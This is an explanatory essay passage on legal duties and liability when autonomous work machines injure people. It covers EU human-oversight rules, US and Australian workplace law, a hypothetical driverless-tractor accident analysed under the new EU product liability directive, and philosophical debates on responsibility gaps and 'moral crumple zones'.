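The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's autonomy, so the article does not require a person to approve every decision.

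Article 14 also requires makers to help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds that this focus on makers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a warning about complacency in the manual would do little for a mine controller who oversees 25 trucks with no time for a break.

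In July 2026, before the duty had begun to apply, EU lawmakers removed work machinery from its direct scope through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that the change is meant to spare makers two overlapping assessments, but its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, notes that the change came at short notice and had long been contentious.

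| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products that reach the market from that day |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14, for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14, for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices; latest date for the matching machinery requirements |

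The uses listed for December 2027 include software that monitors workers' performance. A warehouse could therefore be legally required to have human oversight of the software that checks whether pickers meet their targets, eight months before any such requirement covers the robots that bring them shelves.

### America's general duties, and Australia's

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for autonomous work machines. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce this duty, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible remedy existed. OSHA can show this fairly easily for an unguarded blade, but much less easily for a neural network's blind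 spot that nobody has measured.

The duty protects only the employer's own workers, so it doesn't cover a child beside the field. Congress also bars OSHA from spending money on enforcement at most farms with ten or fewer employees. The maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025, about 14 weeks' pay for a supervisor at $30 an hour, so it gives an owner little reason to hire one.

When an American worker gets hurt on the job, workers' compensation pays for treatment and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In exchange, the worker generally can't sue the employer. The worker can still sue the machine's maker under state product liability law, and in serious cases most of the money is likely to come from that lawsuit. Some states exempt small farms from workers' compensation.

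Australia also relies on general duties, but its duties cover more people. Every state and territory except Victoria has adopted a version of the same model law. A business must protect its workers, and anyone else its work puts at risk, as far as is "reasonably practicable". Designers, manufacturers and suppliers of machines have duties of their own. Exposing someone to a serious risk can be an offence even if no one is injured.

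The model regulations also include a rule on robots and other equipment that starts remotely or automatically. If such a machine could start without warning, the business must not let anyone work right beside it unless suitable controls are in place. Two mine workers in Western Australia faced this danger in 2019, when the trucks they were about to board drove off.

Under the Australian law, cost can justify omitting a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An Australian farmer would therefore find it harder than an American one to defend leaving the gate unlocked to save money. The drawback is uncertainty, since a court may decide what was reasonably practicable only after an accident.

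### One accident, three claims

Suppose a German vegetable farm buys a driverless tractor in 2027. The following June, while working at 10 km/h with nobody watching, it runs over the leg of a picker kneeling to mend a pipe. The tractor's log records its position and the entry "no person detected". The farmer employs the picker, one company built the tractor, and another supplied the software that interprets its camera images.

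The log is evidence for the picker, though it may look like a defence. If her injuries and the position data show that she was in front of the wheel, the entry "no person detected" proves that the software missed her. It does not show why, and possibly nobody can explain it.

Her first and simplest claim is on Germany's compulsory accident insurance, which covers her treatment and pays benefits once she shows that the accident happened at work. As in the United States, she generally can't sue her employer unless he meant to hurt her. The insurer can try to recover its costs from him if he was grossly negligent, for example if he ignored the manual and sent the tractor into rows where he knew people were picking. But the insurance pays nothing for pain and suffering, which gives her a reason to sue the other two companies.

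For those claims she would use the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, which countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026. Hungary had finished by June, while other countries' progress varied widely, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Germany's parliament first debated its bill in March, and the law is due to take effect on the December deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Products that reached the market before that date stay under a 1985 directive, so it will still cover most of the autonomous machines now at work in Europe.

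| Claim | What the picker must prove | Most likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Accident insurance, through the farmer | She was hurt at work | Hardly any |
| Tractor maker | Her injury, a defect in the tractor, and that one caused the other | The tractor was as safe as people can expect |
| Software supplier | The same, and that faulty software made the tractor defective | The maker's design or instructions caused the fault |

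She does not have to prove that either company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. But even that used to be difficult to prove. According to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text of the new directive, injured people have had trouble getting compensation because evidence is hard to gather when a product is complex.

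### When a product is too complex to explain

The directive first helps her obtain evidence. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as the stopping threshold, the results of tests with kneeling dummies and reports of earlier misses. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the material in a form she can understand. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the tractor was defective.

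The court must also presume a defect if the tractor did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. Driving over somebody in plain view on a clear day might count as an obvious malfunction, but doing so in thick dust probably would not.

The last route is designed for products like neural networks. If proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the picker only has to show that a defect is likely, not explain how the network works. The court must then presume the defect, and can presume in the same way that it caused her injury. According to DataGuidance, she must argue that the difficulties are excessive but doesn't have to prove it.

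The maker can rebut all of these presumptions. Its best option would be to accept that the tractor failed to detect her, but argue that no detector is perfect, that human drivers also fail to notice people, and that a tractor that detects 99% of them is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. The directive doesn't settle how much safety people are entitled to expect. But once the court has presumed a defect, the maker needs the evidence, so the shortage of data that has kept driverless tractors away from California's crews would count against the company that sells them. Thorough tests on kneeling dummies would put the maker in a much better position.

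Businesses worry that courts will apply the presumptions too readily. Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on them and warned that differences between countries could increase litigation. A low standard for "likely" would make the maker liable for almost any miss, while a high one would leave the picker no better off than under the old law.

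The directive also limits the maker's defences. The maker can't avoid liability by showing that a later software update introduced the defect, if it controlled the updates. The farmer's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured woman, although her own carelessness may. The maker could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but that defence would be weak here because engineers have long known that people in unusual postures are hard to detect. Individual countries can also remove that defence.

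The software supplier is liable as the maker of a component. It is not liable if the fault lay in the tractor's design or in the tractor maker's instructions, for example if the tractor maker insisted on a stopping threshold of 0.30 when the supplier had recommended 0.20. If both companies are liable, the picker can recover the full amount from either, and the companies divide the cost. A firm that fits a driverless kit to somebody else's tractor, as ASI does at U.S. Sugar, could count as its maker under European law if the change is substantial.

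Time is the picker's main problem. She has three years to sue, but even where the Machinery Regulation applies, the data on safety decisions need to be kept for only one year. Her lawyer should demand within days that both companies preserve their records.

An older rule would give her similar help in California. Since a 1978 case about a loader, once an injured person there shows that a design caused the harm, the maker has had to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states expect the injured person to propose a safer design, such as one with an added radar, which usually means paying an expert. American courts have also long let injured people demand a company's internal documents, so disclosure is less new in the United States.

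### Is anyone to blame?

Both companies might pay even if no one did anything wrong. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make this a general problem. He reasoned that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine acts on rules it has learned, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. It would be unjust to blame them for an act they could not foresee, and we can't blame the machine either.

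The usual reply is that people can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing the particular one. The company could have measured how often its tractor failed to detect kneeling people, even if nobody there could have predicted that it would miss this picker on this afternoon. And somebody decided to sell it for fields where people kneel. We would not excuse a brewery that knows one bottle in a million will burst just because it can't say which one.

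This reply covers most real cases, including every one in which the maker skipped a test or set the threshold to save time. But if the maker tested the tractor well, the farmer followed the instructions, and the tractor still failed to detect her, there may be no wrongdoer, and Matthias is right about such cases. Accidents without a culprit happened long before neural networks, and the law can compensate their victims without finding anyone at fault. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), points out that people often still want to punish somebody, and may choose a person who doesn't deserve it.

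When an autonomous machine hurts someone, the person blamed is often the one nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, a human operator with little real control can take the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

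In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against complacency in its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

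But the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the investigators named that as the probable cause. A duty to watch means little if nobody is ever held responsible for ignoring it. Under Elish's argument, we can still blame a supervisor, but we have to ask what this one could have done. Someone who spends the shift watching television on a phone is in a different position from the trainee at Wilpinjong, who was dealing with one bulldozer when another pushed an excavator into a rock face.

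The Machinery Regulation could be used on either side of that question. It defines the supervisor as the person "responsible for the supervision" of the machine, which an owner's lawyer will quote against the supervisor. But it also requires the machine to perform its safety functions without the supervisor's help and to alert the supervisor when a situation needs intervention. A supervisor who received no alert because the machine had not detected anyone could reply that the law required the machine to detect people.
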